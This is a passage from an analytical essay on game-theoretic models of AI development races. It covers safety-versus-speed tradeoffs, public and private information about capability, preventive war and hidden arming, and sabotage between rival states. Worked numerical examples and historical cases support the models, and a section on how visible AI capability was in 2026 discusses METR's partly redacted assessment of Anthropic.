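If capabilities are public, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, as in Armstrong's model. Suppose the leader's capability is 1 and the enmity is 0.9. Against a rival at 0.9, the leader's safety is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 and the chance of disaster is 89 per cent. Against a rival at 0.2, its safety is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 and the chance falls to 11 per cent. Disclosure therefore makes the race safer when the states are far apart in capability, because the leader can be careful and still win, but more dangerous when they are close,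 because a small cut in safety could decide who wins.

The temptation to cut safety is weaker in a less decisive race. If two states know they are tied and one cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by about m × d/4. Winning instead of the rival is worth e × s, because a state values its own success e more than a rival's and the technology works with probability s. But the cut also makes the state's technology less reliable in the half of cases it would have won anyway, a loss of d/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/(m × e).

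With an enmity of 0.9, tied states choose a safety level of 0.22 when m = 10 and 0.44 when m = 5. They take every precaution when m is 2.2 or less.

The next table gives the equilibrium for wider gaps when capabilities are public, calculated from the paper's payoffs with an enmity of 0.9. Every column except the last uses m = 5.

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Laggard's chance of winning | Risk of disaster | Risk if m = 10 |
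|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 50% | 56% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 41% | 53% | 73% |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 28% | 35% | 45% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 16% | 10% | 9% |

A wide gap makes the race safer because the leader is careful and usually wins. The laggard does not become more careful. It has little to lose by neglecting safety, since at an enmity of 0.9 its rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1 to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that states are often willing to develop safely when they know they are behind, but their model does not support this at high enmity. A laggard in the model also cannot drop out, though they suggest adding that option in future work.

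The results of Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment do not support the idea of cautious laggards either.

### When public information is more dangerous

The average risk depends on how often the states turn out to be close in capability. The next table uses Armstrong's formulas for two racers, which apply when the racer with the higher performance always wins. A state can gain at most 1 in performance by cutting safety, so the higher the maximum capability μ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less on taking risks.

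| Enmity | Maximum capability | Neither knows | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger, but noted that private information could be riskier than public information when enmity and the importance of capability (μ) are low. When capabilities are private, a careless winner has low capability, so both racers must be weak. Doubling μ quarters the chance that both fall below a given low level. When capabilities are public, the winner is careless if its rival is close behind, and doubling μ only roughly halves the chance of that. Public information therefore becomes more dangerous than private information as μ rises.

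Emery-Xu and colleagues added that whether public or private information is more dangerous also depends on decisiveness, m. With an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, they found public information more dangerous when m is above 6 and less dangerous below that. The average risk with public information, calculated from their payoffs, is about 39 per cent at m = 5 and 52 per cent at m = 10.

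Lower decisiveness raises the risk by giving careless laggards a better chance of winning, but it also reduces the reward for cutting corners. This second effect is strong when capabilities are public, because states in a close race had been cutting safety to gain a tiny advantage that no longer decides who wins. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind. They never learn that they are in a close race, and they respond more slowly as luck becomes more important.

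Private information can be riskier than public information even when decisiveness is at its maximum, as in the first row of the table. The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, as if decisiveness alone determined which is riskier.

Ignorance is the safest case in all these comparisons, and Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that it is never more dangerous than private information.

The 2022 draft suggests that decisiveness in AI, m, is high if progress comes from running known algorithms on more computing power, because a racer with more resources can then be fairly sure of staying ahead. It is lower if nobody knows which algorithm will work.

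The draft describes the players as "firms or states" building transformative AI, while the published paper describes them only as states. The basic model is otherwise the same, and the change gives the players none of the powers that distinguish a state from a firm, such as the power to attack.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the model so far, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. A laggard might also run dangerous tests before the race ends, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions. This makes the race more dangerous regardless of what the states know.

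Suppose the enmity is 0.9, the maximum capability is 1.44, the higher performance always wins and neither state knows any capability. If only the winner's safety counts, each state chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If both states' safety counts equally, each chooses 0.44 and the risk is 56 per cent. In the second case, each state bears the whole loss in its chance of winning from its own precautions, while its rival's carelessness can still cause a disaster. When states know their own capabilities, counting the loser's safety creates a further problem, because the loser is usually the weaker and less careful state.

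Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider states that differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. They expect democracies to consider it worse than autocracies do. A democracy would then take fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it has to keep up with a less careful rival.

### Historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four historical cases, one for each combination of a wide or narrow gap and public or private information. Their case of a wide gap and private information, which they count as high-risk, began in the late 1950s, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's stock of intercontinental missiles. American officials had no proof either way and the Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet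 Union had 4.

The launch of Sputnik in 1957 is their example of a narrow gap that became public. President Eisenhower had not treated satellites as urgent, but after Sputnik he gave the delayed American project priority. The United States launched a satellite four months later. They contrast Sputnik with South Africa's nuclear program, which secretly built weapons from the 1970s without setting off a race. Their fourth case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that are openly far behind the nuclear powers mostly choose not to race.

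These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. In the missile case, a state built more weapons, which is different from making each one less safe. South Africa is an odd example of a narrow gap, since the model compares rivals racing for the same prize and South Africa was not close to either superpower in capability. As Emery-Xu and colleagues say, states may also stay in the treaty because they fear punishment or want the civilian technology it offers.

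The atomic bomb is a better example of changing decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States was certain enough to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased spending. It later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller and others still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Uncertainty about the rival also mattered. Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

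### Why the two theories treat information differently

In the bargaining example, hidden strength can lead to war because A has to make an offer without knowing what B would accept. Once A knows, it can adjust the offer and both sides can avoid the losses of war, just as easily if they are equally strong as if they are not.

The racers in Emery-Xu's model can change only their level of safety, and when they learn that they are equally strong, each has a reason to lower it. If they could also bargain, learning that they were close in strength might help them agree on how to share the prize, provided they could trust the winner to keep the agreement.

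The missile race shows both processes. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet strength to gain concessions, as a weak state in a bargaining model would. But the United States could respond by racing, which B's rival in the simple example cannot do.

The race result also depends on the states choosing their level of safety once and for all. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms respond to each other over time, and restraint is easier when they are open about their progress. For moderate levels of risk, restraint holds only if each firm can see the other's progress within a certain time. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that information could play a different role if states could make agreements and respond to each other's behaviour.

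### Choosing what to reveal

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models the choice of whether to disclose, which Emery-Xu's model leaves out. In Ding's model, a laboratory finds proof that its AI has a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, others can protect themselves, for example by patching software, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up, because news of the lead would otherwise discourage it.

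Advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up, so they publish fewer warnings. The rival knows this, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress than it would if every laboratory had to publish warnings.

Suppose 60 per cent of the laboratories that find such a danger are advanced, and the rival gains by speeding up only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be facing an advanced one. Publishing is worth 2 to a laboratory, minus a reporting cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories publish 10 per cent of the time and the others 15 per cent, so half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories and the rival is indifferent about speeding up.

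If a government subsidy raises the value of publishing from 2 to 3, the number of warnings rises by half, but the rival now speeds up after 75 per cent of them. Advanced laboratories still account for half the warnings, so an observer who looked only at who was publishing would not notice that competition had intensified.

Ding shows that voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident overall if a laboratory's only reward for publishing them is a lower chance of an accident that would also harm it. The laboratory then publishes only when the protection outweighs the added danger from its rival. With a subsidy, a laboratory may publish for the money, so its warnings may not reduce the risk.

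### How visible AI capability is in 2026

Outsiders can test a company's released models, but not the more advanced ones it keeps to itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and helped others fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that the public record does not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But even a rumour can make a rival react. OpenAI has reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

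The most detailed outside look at a leading company's progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Before this assessment, most information about the technology and its risks had come from the AI companies themselves.

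METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The same concern keeps advanced laboratories from disclosing information in Ding's model. Better access to the evidence would not have resolved every question, since METR reported that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

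Anthropic had also published a risk report in August and given METR a fuller private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

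Capability in 2026 is therefore only partly public. Rivals can see released models and the conclusions of some outside assessments, but much of the evidence about unreleased systems stays inside the companies. METR's assessment also covers only one company, which invited METR in, and it measures how fast that company is improving more than its lead over rivals.

Governments may know more than the public about their rivals' capabilities because they can spy. Spying can also help a government that is behind catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that espionage gave the Soviet Union the atomic bomb a year or two earlier.

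## Shifting power and promises that do not bind

A state that expects to become much weaker may attack even when neither side is hiding anything, because it cannot hold its rival to a promise about how the rival will act once it is stronger. Good spies may tell a government exactly how fast its rival is gaining on it, but they cannot make such a promise binding. Whether the state attacks depends on what it could get by fighting now and what a stronger rival would leave it later.

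### When a declining state attacks

Suppose A is growing stronger and B weaker. They share something that produces a benefit every year, such as a province that yields revenue, and the whole stream of benefits is worth 1. B would win a war now with probability p₁, but if it waits, its chance will fall to p₂ and stay there. The winner takes the whole stream for good. War also reduces B's payoff by c because a ruined province yields less revenue for years. B's payoff from attacking now is therefore p₁ − c.

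To find B's payoff from peace, we can split the stream into the benefits that come before the shift in power and those that come after it. The later benefits make up a share δ of the total value, so δ is high if B is patient or the shift is close. Before the shift, the most A can give B is everything, which is worth 1 − δ. After the shift, A can leave B with just enough to keep it from fighting. That is p₂ − c, or nothing if war would cost B more than it could hope to win. B therefore attacks if

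p₁ − c > (1 − δ) + δ × max(0, p₂ − c),

where max(0, p₂ − c) means whichever of the two is larger.

The table shows what B does if it has an even chance of winning now, war reduces its payoff by 0.2, and 90 per cent of the value comes after the shift.

| B's later chance of winning | Payoff from attacking now | Most B can get from peace | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.325 | Waits |
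| 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.28 | Attacks |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Attacks |

B changes its mind when its later chance is about 0.42, so a fall of eight percentage points is enough to make it attack.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The shift happens on schedule whatever the two states do. A war settles the dispute permanently, so B cannot weaken A a little and then go back to bargaining. After the shift, A makes all the demands and takes as much as it can without provoking a war. Both states know all these numbers.

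### Why later concessions cannot buy peace

Suppose war would also reduce A's payoff by 0.2, so that each state would get 0.3 by fighting now. If they split the benefits evenly forever, each would get 0.5. But once B's chance of winning has fallen to 0.05, A could get 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 by fighting, so it would no longer accept half.

B would settle for much less than half. If A gave B all the benefits before the shift, which are worth 0.1, B would need only 22 per cent of the later benefits to do as well as it could by attacking. A would keep 78 per cent, which is slightly better for A than a war. But A could break this promise without fighting, by withholding B's share. With a 5 per cent chance of victory and a cost of 0.2, B would lose more by fighting for its share than by giving it up.

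A may sincerely intend to pay when it makes the offer, but B can see in advance that A will have no reason to pay later. More information would not change B's decision, because B is not mistaken about anything.

Powell had historical reasons for studying wars between well-informed states. In models where private information is the only obstacle to peace, a state that learns what its rival would accept always concedes it. Powell thought this gave a strange account of the Second World War. In 1938, British officials did not know how far Hitler's ambitions went. As they learned more, they became more willing to fight, because they concluded that he wanted more than they would ever concede. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Powell accepted that uncertainty affected the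 war's timing, since Hitler probably would not have pressed Poland in 1939 if he had known that Britain would stand firm. Uncertainty about strength also does not explain why the sides in long civil wars keep fighting, because after several years each usually has a good idea of how strong the other is.

### How large a shift makes war unavoidable

Powell's own condition for war is harder to meet than the one above. He asked how much a rising state could credibly promise to give up after the shift. His answer was everything except what it could then secure for itself by fighting. If we call that amount w, B attacks when

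p₁ − c > (1 − δ) + δ × (1 − w).

In the example, A could secure 0.75 by fighting after B's chance had fallen to 0.05, so it could promise B up to 0.25 of the later benefits. Peace would then be worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325 to B, compared with 0.3 from attacking. The shift that leads to an attack under the first condition is therefore compatible with peace under Powell's.

Avoiding a war after the shift saves 0.4 in costs, and the conditions differ in how they divide that saving. B attacks when its later chance of winning is below 0.42 if A gets all of the saving, 0.22 if they share it equally, and 0.02 if B gets all of it. Powell's condition describes this last case. When it holds, no peaceful agreement can last, however the states bargain. Otherwise, peace is possible, but a rising state that demands a large share of the saving may still provoke an attack.

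Very patient states care almost entirely about what happens after the shift. For them, Powell's condition means that war is unavoidable if the new bargaining range lies wholly outside the old one. In the earlier example of a preventive motive, A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and war costs each side 0.1. B's share can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 before the shift and from 0.1 to 0.3 after it. The two ranges just touch, so a peaceful deal is barely possible, and any larger shift would rule it out. Powell measured the cost of war as the fraction of the prize it destroys. By that measure, a war that destroys a fifth of the prize is unavoidable only if the shift is larger than 25 percentage points.

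The shift also has to be fast to cause war. If A's chance of winning rises a little each year, A can compensate its rival for each small loss in advance. A large jump in a single year may cause a loss too big for A to offset beforehand.

Powell argued that other commitment problems work the same way. A state that keeps negotiating instead of striking first gives its rival the chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Conceding strategic territory also shifts power, but Fearon later showed that if each piece makes A only slightly stronger, A can take one piece after another without ever giving B enough reason to fight. In this model, war requires an abrupt change, such as the loss of a mountain pass. So Finland's fear of further Soviet demands would explain the Winter War only if losing the islands, or something Stalin asked for next, would have suddenly weakened Finland.

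War can also make sense when power is not shifting, if peace requires expensive deterrence. Suppose two very patient states spend a combined 15 per cent of their resources every year on deterring each other, and a war would destroy 10 per cent. At least one of them would do better by attacking, since the winner could stop spending on defence. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

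### Prizes that no one can share

Emery-Xu and colleagues left bargaining out of their race model because the winner of a race for a decisive technology may gain so much power that there are no shares to divide. Powell's argument about indivisible prizes suggests that the racers would still have something to bargain over.

We can check this with their payoffs. Take two equally capable states with an enmity of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 10. Each chooses a safety level of 0.22, so the race ends in disaster 78 per cent of the time and is worth 0.12 to each state. Suppose they instead toss a coin, and the winner develops the technology alone, taking every precaution. Each state then has an even chance of getting 1 for winning or 0.1 for seeing its rival succeed safely, so the toss is worth 0.55 to each.

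Both states prefer the coin toss to racing, even though it doesn't divide anything between them, but the loser has an incentive to race anyway. Its payoff is 0.1 if it stands aside, and it can get about 0.72 if it enters the race while the winner is still taking every precaution. The winner knows this, so it has little reason to be that careful.

So even a decisive prize does not rule out a bargain. Other scholars have argued that some disputes, such as those over sacred places, become indivisible because of how people think and talk about them. Powell replied that this may make states bargain harder, but that they could still hold a lottery. Both sides would have to agree on the odds, though, and racers who hide their capabilities might not. Private information would then be an obstacle as well.

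Emery-Xu and colleagues can still defend leaving bargaining out of their model, because the states will race anyway if nobody can enforce a coin toss or a promise to share the gains. In bargaining theory, though, a state may also attack when no deal will hold. If the prize is decisive, the loser's later chance of winning a war is close to zero. In the first condition above, B then attacks whenever p₁ − c is greater than 1 − δ. With a cost of 0.2 and a δ of 0.9, it attacks if its present chance of winning is above 30 per cent. The lack of enforcement is therefore also a reason to expect preventive attacks, provided the technology would be that decisive.

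### Technology that arrives by chance

In the models so far, both states know when power will shift. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) studies a new military technology that might arrive at any time. In the simplest case, B already has the technology and A has a fixed chance of acquiring it in each period.

Suppose B would win a war with probability 0.9 while it alone has the technology, and 0.5 once both have it. War costs each side 0.1, and δ is 0.9. B can therefore get 0.8 by attacking now. Once A has the technology, B can keep at most 0.6, assuming, as in Powell's condition, that B gets everything saved by avoiding war. If A has a 5 per cent chance of success in each period, peace can be worth up to 0.88 to B, so B does not attack. If the chance is 20 per cent, peace is worth at most 0.74, so B attacks. B attacks when the chance is above about 11 per cent.

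In this case, a shift smaller than the combined cost of war (0.2) never causes an attack, however likely the shift is. A larger shift causes an attack only if it is likely enough. Bas and Coe therefore expect states to fight over shifts that might never have happened, and sometimes to ignore shifts that do happen.

Bas and Coe's clearest case is the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, northern Māori tribes got guns from European traders and attacked tribes that had none. The fighting lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, killed more than a quarter of the Māori population. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes expected their rivals to get guns soon and attacked while they still had the advantage. This fits the model, but muskets also made conquest easier, and the tribes may have attacked for that reason alone.

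### Waiting until the rival is close

A weapons programme usually becomes more likely to succeed over time. Bas and Coe show that this gives the state that already has the technology a reason to wait before attacking, since it can put off the losses of war while success is still unlikely. Suppose A's chance of success is 3 per cent in the first year, 6 in the second, 9 in the third and 15 in the fourth. With the payoffs above, B waits for three years and attacks at the start of the fourth. By then there is a 17 per cent chance that A has already succeeded.

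This gives A a reason to hide its progress. If B could see that progress, it would wait until A was about to succeed and then attack, but if B has to guess, its estimate of the chance that A will succeed in any one year may never be high enough to justify a war.

Bas and Coe use this to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it had the atomic bomb. In 1946 President Truman wrote in a note to himself, "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on ...". American intelligence thought that the Soviet Union would most likely test a bomb by 1953, with a small chance of a test in 1951 or 1952. According to Bas and Coe, American leaders were still waiting when the Soviet Union, by luck, tested one in 1949.

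Other historians think that the United States held back because it had demobilised most of its forces, or because the public would not have accepted an unprovoked attack. Bas and Coe reply that the United States took only two years to rearm after the Soviet test, so it could have prepared earlier if it had thought the danger was close. They accept that their model cannot settle which explanation is right.

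### When neither side has the technology

Bas and Coe also consider two states that both lack the technology, which is closer to the position of states in a race. If one is much more likely to get it first, the other may attack before either succeeds. In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept. In this model, it may also expect a later war, because whichever state gets the technology first might attack to keep the other from getting it. Fighting now becomes more attractive if both the expected peace and the possible later war look bad.

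Bas and Coe's example is the Six-Day War of 1967. Israel and Egypt both had nuclear weapons programmes, and Israel's was much closer to success. Some recent historians argue that Israel feared an Egyptian strike on its nuclear reactor at Dimona and attacked first to stop it. If so, Israel launched a preemptive attack to avert a preventive one. Bas and Coe note that many of the claims behind this history are controversial.

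They expect such wars to be rare when nobody knows what the next technology will do, because most new technologies change the balance of power only slightly. Egypt and Israel, by contrast, could see what nuclear weapons had done for other countries. *Peaceful Uncertainty* similarly concludes that when states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, commitment problems still cause wars, but less often than in models where states foresee those shifts.

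In Bas and Coe's model, states cannot choose whether to pursue the technology, and a war ends the dispute for good. For simplicity, Bas and Coe leave out limited attacks that would only delay the rival. They suggest that a state would choose between a limited attack and a war by comparing their costs and chances of success. A limited attack might be less destructive, but the attacker might have to repeat it.

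### Hidden arming

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. Because these investments are a choice, a rival can deter them by threatening to attack. Debs and Monteiro conclude that if the rival can see every investment, the rising state does not dare to invest and there is no war. War becomes possible when a state can arm in secret.

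In the basic model, A can pay to arm in the first of two periods, which would make it stronger in the second. B may fail to detect this, but it never sees false signs of arming. B then either makes an offer or attacks. An attack stops A from becoming stronger but does not destroy it, so the war resembles a strike on a weapons programme.

Suppose the benefit in each period is worth 1, and fighting at present strengths is worth 0.4 to each state. Arming reduces A's payoff by 0.1 but would raise A's value of fighting in the second period from 0.4 to 0.8. B makes the offers and gives A only as much as A could get by fighting. If B knows that A is arming and lets it, B gets 0.6 now and 0.2 later, a total of 0.8. If B attacks, it gets 0.4 now and 0.6 later, a total of 1. B therefore attacks whenever it detects arming. If detection is certain, A would lose 0.1 by arming without gaining anything,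 so it does not arm and there is no war.

The next table shows what happens when detection is less certain, using the formulas in Debs and Monteiro's appendix.

| Chance that B detects arming | Chance that A arms | Chance of war | Share of wars in which A was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | – |

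When detection is unreliable, each state has to be unpredictable. B would always attack if A always armed, which would make arming pointless. But if A never armed, B would not attack without evidence, so A could often arm without being attacked. In equilibrium, B sometimes attacks without evidence, and in some of these cases A was not arming.

As B gets better at detecting whether A is arming, war becomes slightly less likely, until the chance of detection reaches 75 per cent and war no longer happens. Arming would gain A 0.4 if B neither noticed nor attacked. With a one in four chance of escaping notice, A can expect to gain at most 0.1, which is what it spends on arming. Just below 75 per cent, A arms more often than when B has no intelligence at all. If B's spies are good, B is reassured when they find nothing, so A can arm more often before B becomes worried enough to attack without evidence.

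In Powell's model, states can go to war even with full information, because only war can stop the shift in power. Full information prevents war in Debs and Monteiro's model, because A can avoid the shift by not arming and B can see whether A has armed. Transparency can therefore prevent a war over a secret weapons programme, but it does little if power is shifting because one economy is growing faster than the other.

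Debs and Monteiro also study a longer game in which an attack delays the rival for a number of periods before it can try to arm again. A longer delay makes an attack more worthwhile. Suppose arming would raise A's value from fighting by 0.1 in every later period, an attack wastes 0.2 once, and each period counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. B will not attack to delay A by only one period, but it may attack to delay A by two or more.

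In this longer game, B could also pay A not to arm. But regular payments give B another reason to attack, since an attack would keep A weak for a while without any payments. Debs and Monteiro show that the deal can fail for this reason even if both states are very patient.

### Watching a weapons programme

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that chooses to pursue nuclear weapons and a rival that watches its progress over time. If the two states reach no deal, the rival waits until the weapon seems close and then attacks. The outcome depends partly on luck in how quickly the programme advances and when the rival finds out. It may be a surprise weapon, a crisis over the programme's suspected progress or a war that turns out to be mistaken.

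In one version, which Bas and Coe set out in an appendix, A's programme has two stages. B sometimes receives reliable intelligence about which stage A has reached, and attacks at once if it learns that A has reached the second. Otherwise, B has to estimate A's stage from the time that has passed. Suppose that in each period A has a 20 per cent chance of moving to the second stage and, once there, a 10 per cent chance of completing a weapon, which B would know about at once. After one period with neither intelligence nor a weapon, B should put the chance that A is in the second stage at 18 per cent. After four such periods, the chance is 52 per cent.

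B may therefore attack without new evidence if it hears nothing for long enough. If it attacks after four periods without news, there is a 48 per cent chance that the programme is still in its first stage. A report that A has made no progress resets the count and makes B willing to wait again.

If the first stage is harder than the second, the absence of a weapon has less effect on B's estimate of the chance that the programme has reached the second stage. With a 10 per cent chance of reaching that stage and a 20 per cent chance of then completing a weapon, the estimate never rises above 44 per cent. A programme in the second stage would probably produce a weapon before long, so the lack of one suggests that the programme is still in the first.

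The threat of attack deters less here than in Debs and Monteiro's basic model. B does not attack as soon as it learns that A is investing, because the weapon may still be years away. Without a deal, A therefore keeps investing whenever it can, hoping to finish before B acts. Bas and Coe also warn that delaying a programme or improving intelligence about it may encourage a state to build weapons. Their earlier model suggests one reason delays might do this. A slower programme gives B less reason to attack soon, so A can pursue it more safely.

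In related work on deals to stop a weapons programme, Bas and Coe find that a deal is possible only if a costly conflict would otherwise occur. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, and the threat that enforces it is immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer may refuse an early one and keep building.

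In Bas and Coe's 2016 model, the state that might attack can make offers, wait or attack, but it has no programme of its own to speed up. The other state chooses whether to invest in a programme, but neither state decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the programme cannot cause a disaster that hurts them both. In an AI race, the laggard would have to compare attacking with cutting its own safety precautions. The leader might also cut precautions to finish before the laggard attacks.

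## Races in which the laggard can sabotage or strike

With a few extra assumptions, the laggard in Armstrong's two-team race can attack the leader. The following example uses invented numbers and is not a published model. As before, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.4 and the laggard's expected payoff is 0.2 if it lets the leader win.

Suppose the laggard can instead strike the leader's programme before the race ends. The strike costs the laggard 0.1 and works half the time. If it works, the lead disappears, and the two teams, now equal, agree to build the AI together with every precaution and share its value of 1. That gives each of them 0.5. If the strike fails, the race goes on and the laggard gets 0.2 as before. The strike is therefore worth

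0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.25.

This is more than 0.2, so the laggard strikes. In general, the laggard does better by striking when the strike's chance of success, multiplied by the gain from parity over waiting, exceeds the strike's cost. Here that product is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.15, and the cost is 0.1. If the cost were 0.2, the laggard would wait.

The leader can also prevent the strike by making defeat less painful for the laggard. Suppose it makes concessions that cut the enmity to 0.4. The laggard then has less reason to undercut, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Waiting is now worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the laggard, the same as a strike, so the laggard gains nothing by striking.

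The next table gives the value of waiting for other leads and levels of enmity. With the original cost and odds, the laggard strikes when waiting is worth less than 0.3.

| Lead | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15, strikes | 0.10, strikes | 0.03, strikes |
| 0.2 | 0.30, waits | 0.20, strikes | 0.05, strikes |
| 0.4 | 0.60, waits | 0.40, waits | 0.10, strikes |

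In this race, a larger lead can remove the laggard's reason to strike, whereas in bargaining theory a larger shift in power gives the declining side more reason to attack. A leader that is far ahead can be careful and still win, and a moderately hostile laggard worries more about a careless winner than about losing. Once enmity is above 0.7, though, even a perfectly safe defeat is worth less than 0.3 to the laggard, so it strikes however large the lead is.

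### What parity is worth

The illustration depends heavily on the assumption that parity is worth 0.5. In Armstrong's own model, two tied teams that know each other's strength take no precautions, so a tie ends in disaster and is worth nothing. A strike that led to such a tie would be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0, so the laggard would not strike.

The result is similar in a less decisive race. With Emery-Xu and colleagues' payoffs, an enmity of 0.5 and a decisiveness of 6, a tie is worth 0.5 to each state. A state that is 0.2 behind already gets about 0.48, because the leader is more careful than a tied rival would be. The laggard would therefore gain almost nothing by wiping out the lead.

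So a laggard has little reason to attack just to level the race, unless doing so might lead to a better outcome, such as a lasting deal. Equal teams might manage a deal that unequal teams could not, because a leader that breaks an agreement will probably win, while an equal that breaks one faces an even race. But equals are also tempted to cheat, as in the coin toss between tied states. A laggard would have more reason to strike if it could set the leader back far enough to take the lead, since it could then win while still taking some safety precautions.

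### How the leader might respond

Suppose the strike also lowers the leader's payoff by 0.1. A leader that expects the strike then gets 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.35, compared with 0.4 in a race without strikes. The leader can try to avoid this loss by conceding or hurrying.

Suppose the leader concedes by promising the laggard a tenth of the prize, which cuts the enmity to 0.4. The leader keeps 0.9 of the prize and its AI works half the time, so its payoff is 0.45. That is more than the 0.4 it would get without the concession if nobody could attack. The leader would want to make the concession even without a threat, but the commitment problem stops it. The threat of a strike makes it more urgent to find a promise the laggard will believe.

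The leader can hurry without a promise from either team. If it could finish before the laggard was ready to strike, it would accept any safety level above 0.35 to do so. At 0.36, the chance of disaster is 64 per cent instead of 60, and the laggard's payoff falls from 0.2 to 0.18. Both teams are worse off than in a race where strikes are impossible, even though no strike takes place.

Neither sabotage nor a military strike has a close counterpart among companies, which cannot lawfully attack one another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine remedies for a race among firms, including consolidation, limits on resources and the entry of a cautious public developer. These remedies work by changing how each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Among states, a remedy can also change who wants to attack. For example, merging a country's laboratories might lead them to develop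 AI more safely but also convince a rival government that it was about to lose the race.

### Root's sequence of games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, models the United States and China in a series of games where sabotage is one of the moves. It adds a new feature at each step. The first game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the opening example of careful and hurried racers. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each state does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it.

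Sabotage doesn't produce growth, but an example with invented numbers, not Root's, shows why a state might still choose it. Suppose each state grows by 3 if nobody interferes, and sabotage reduces the saboteur's growth by 0.5 and its target's by 1.5. A lone saboteur then grows by 2.5 and its victim by 1.5, while two saboteurs grow by 1 each. States that cared only about their own growth would never sabotage. But suppose each state also cares about the gap between them, and gives each point of that gap the same weight as a point of its own growth. The table gives the American payoff, then the Chinese one.

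| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 3.5 |
| **US sabotages** | 3.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Sabotage is now the better choice for each state, whatever the other does. In this example, that is true when a point of the gap has more than half the weight of a point of growth.

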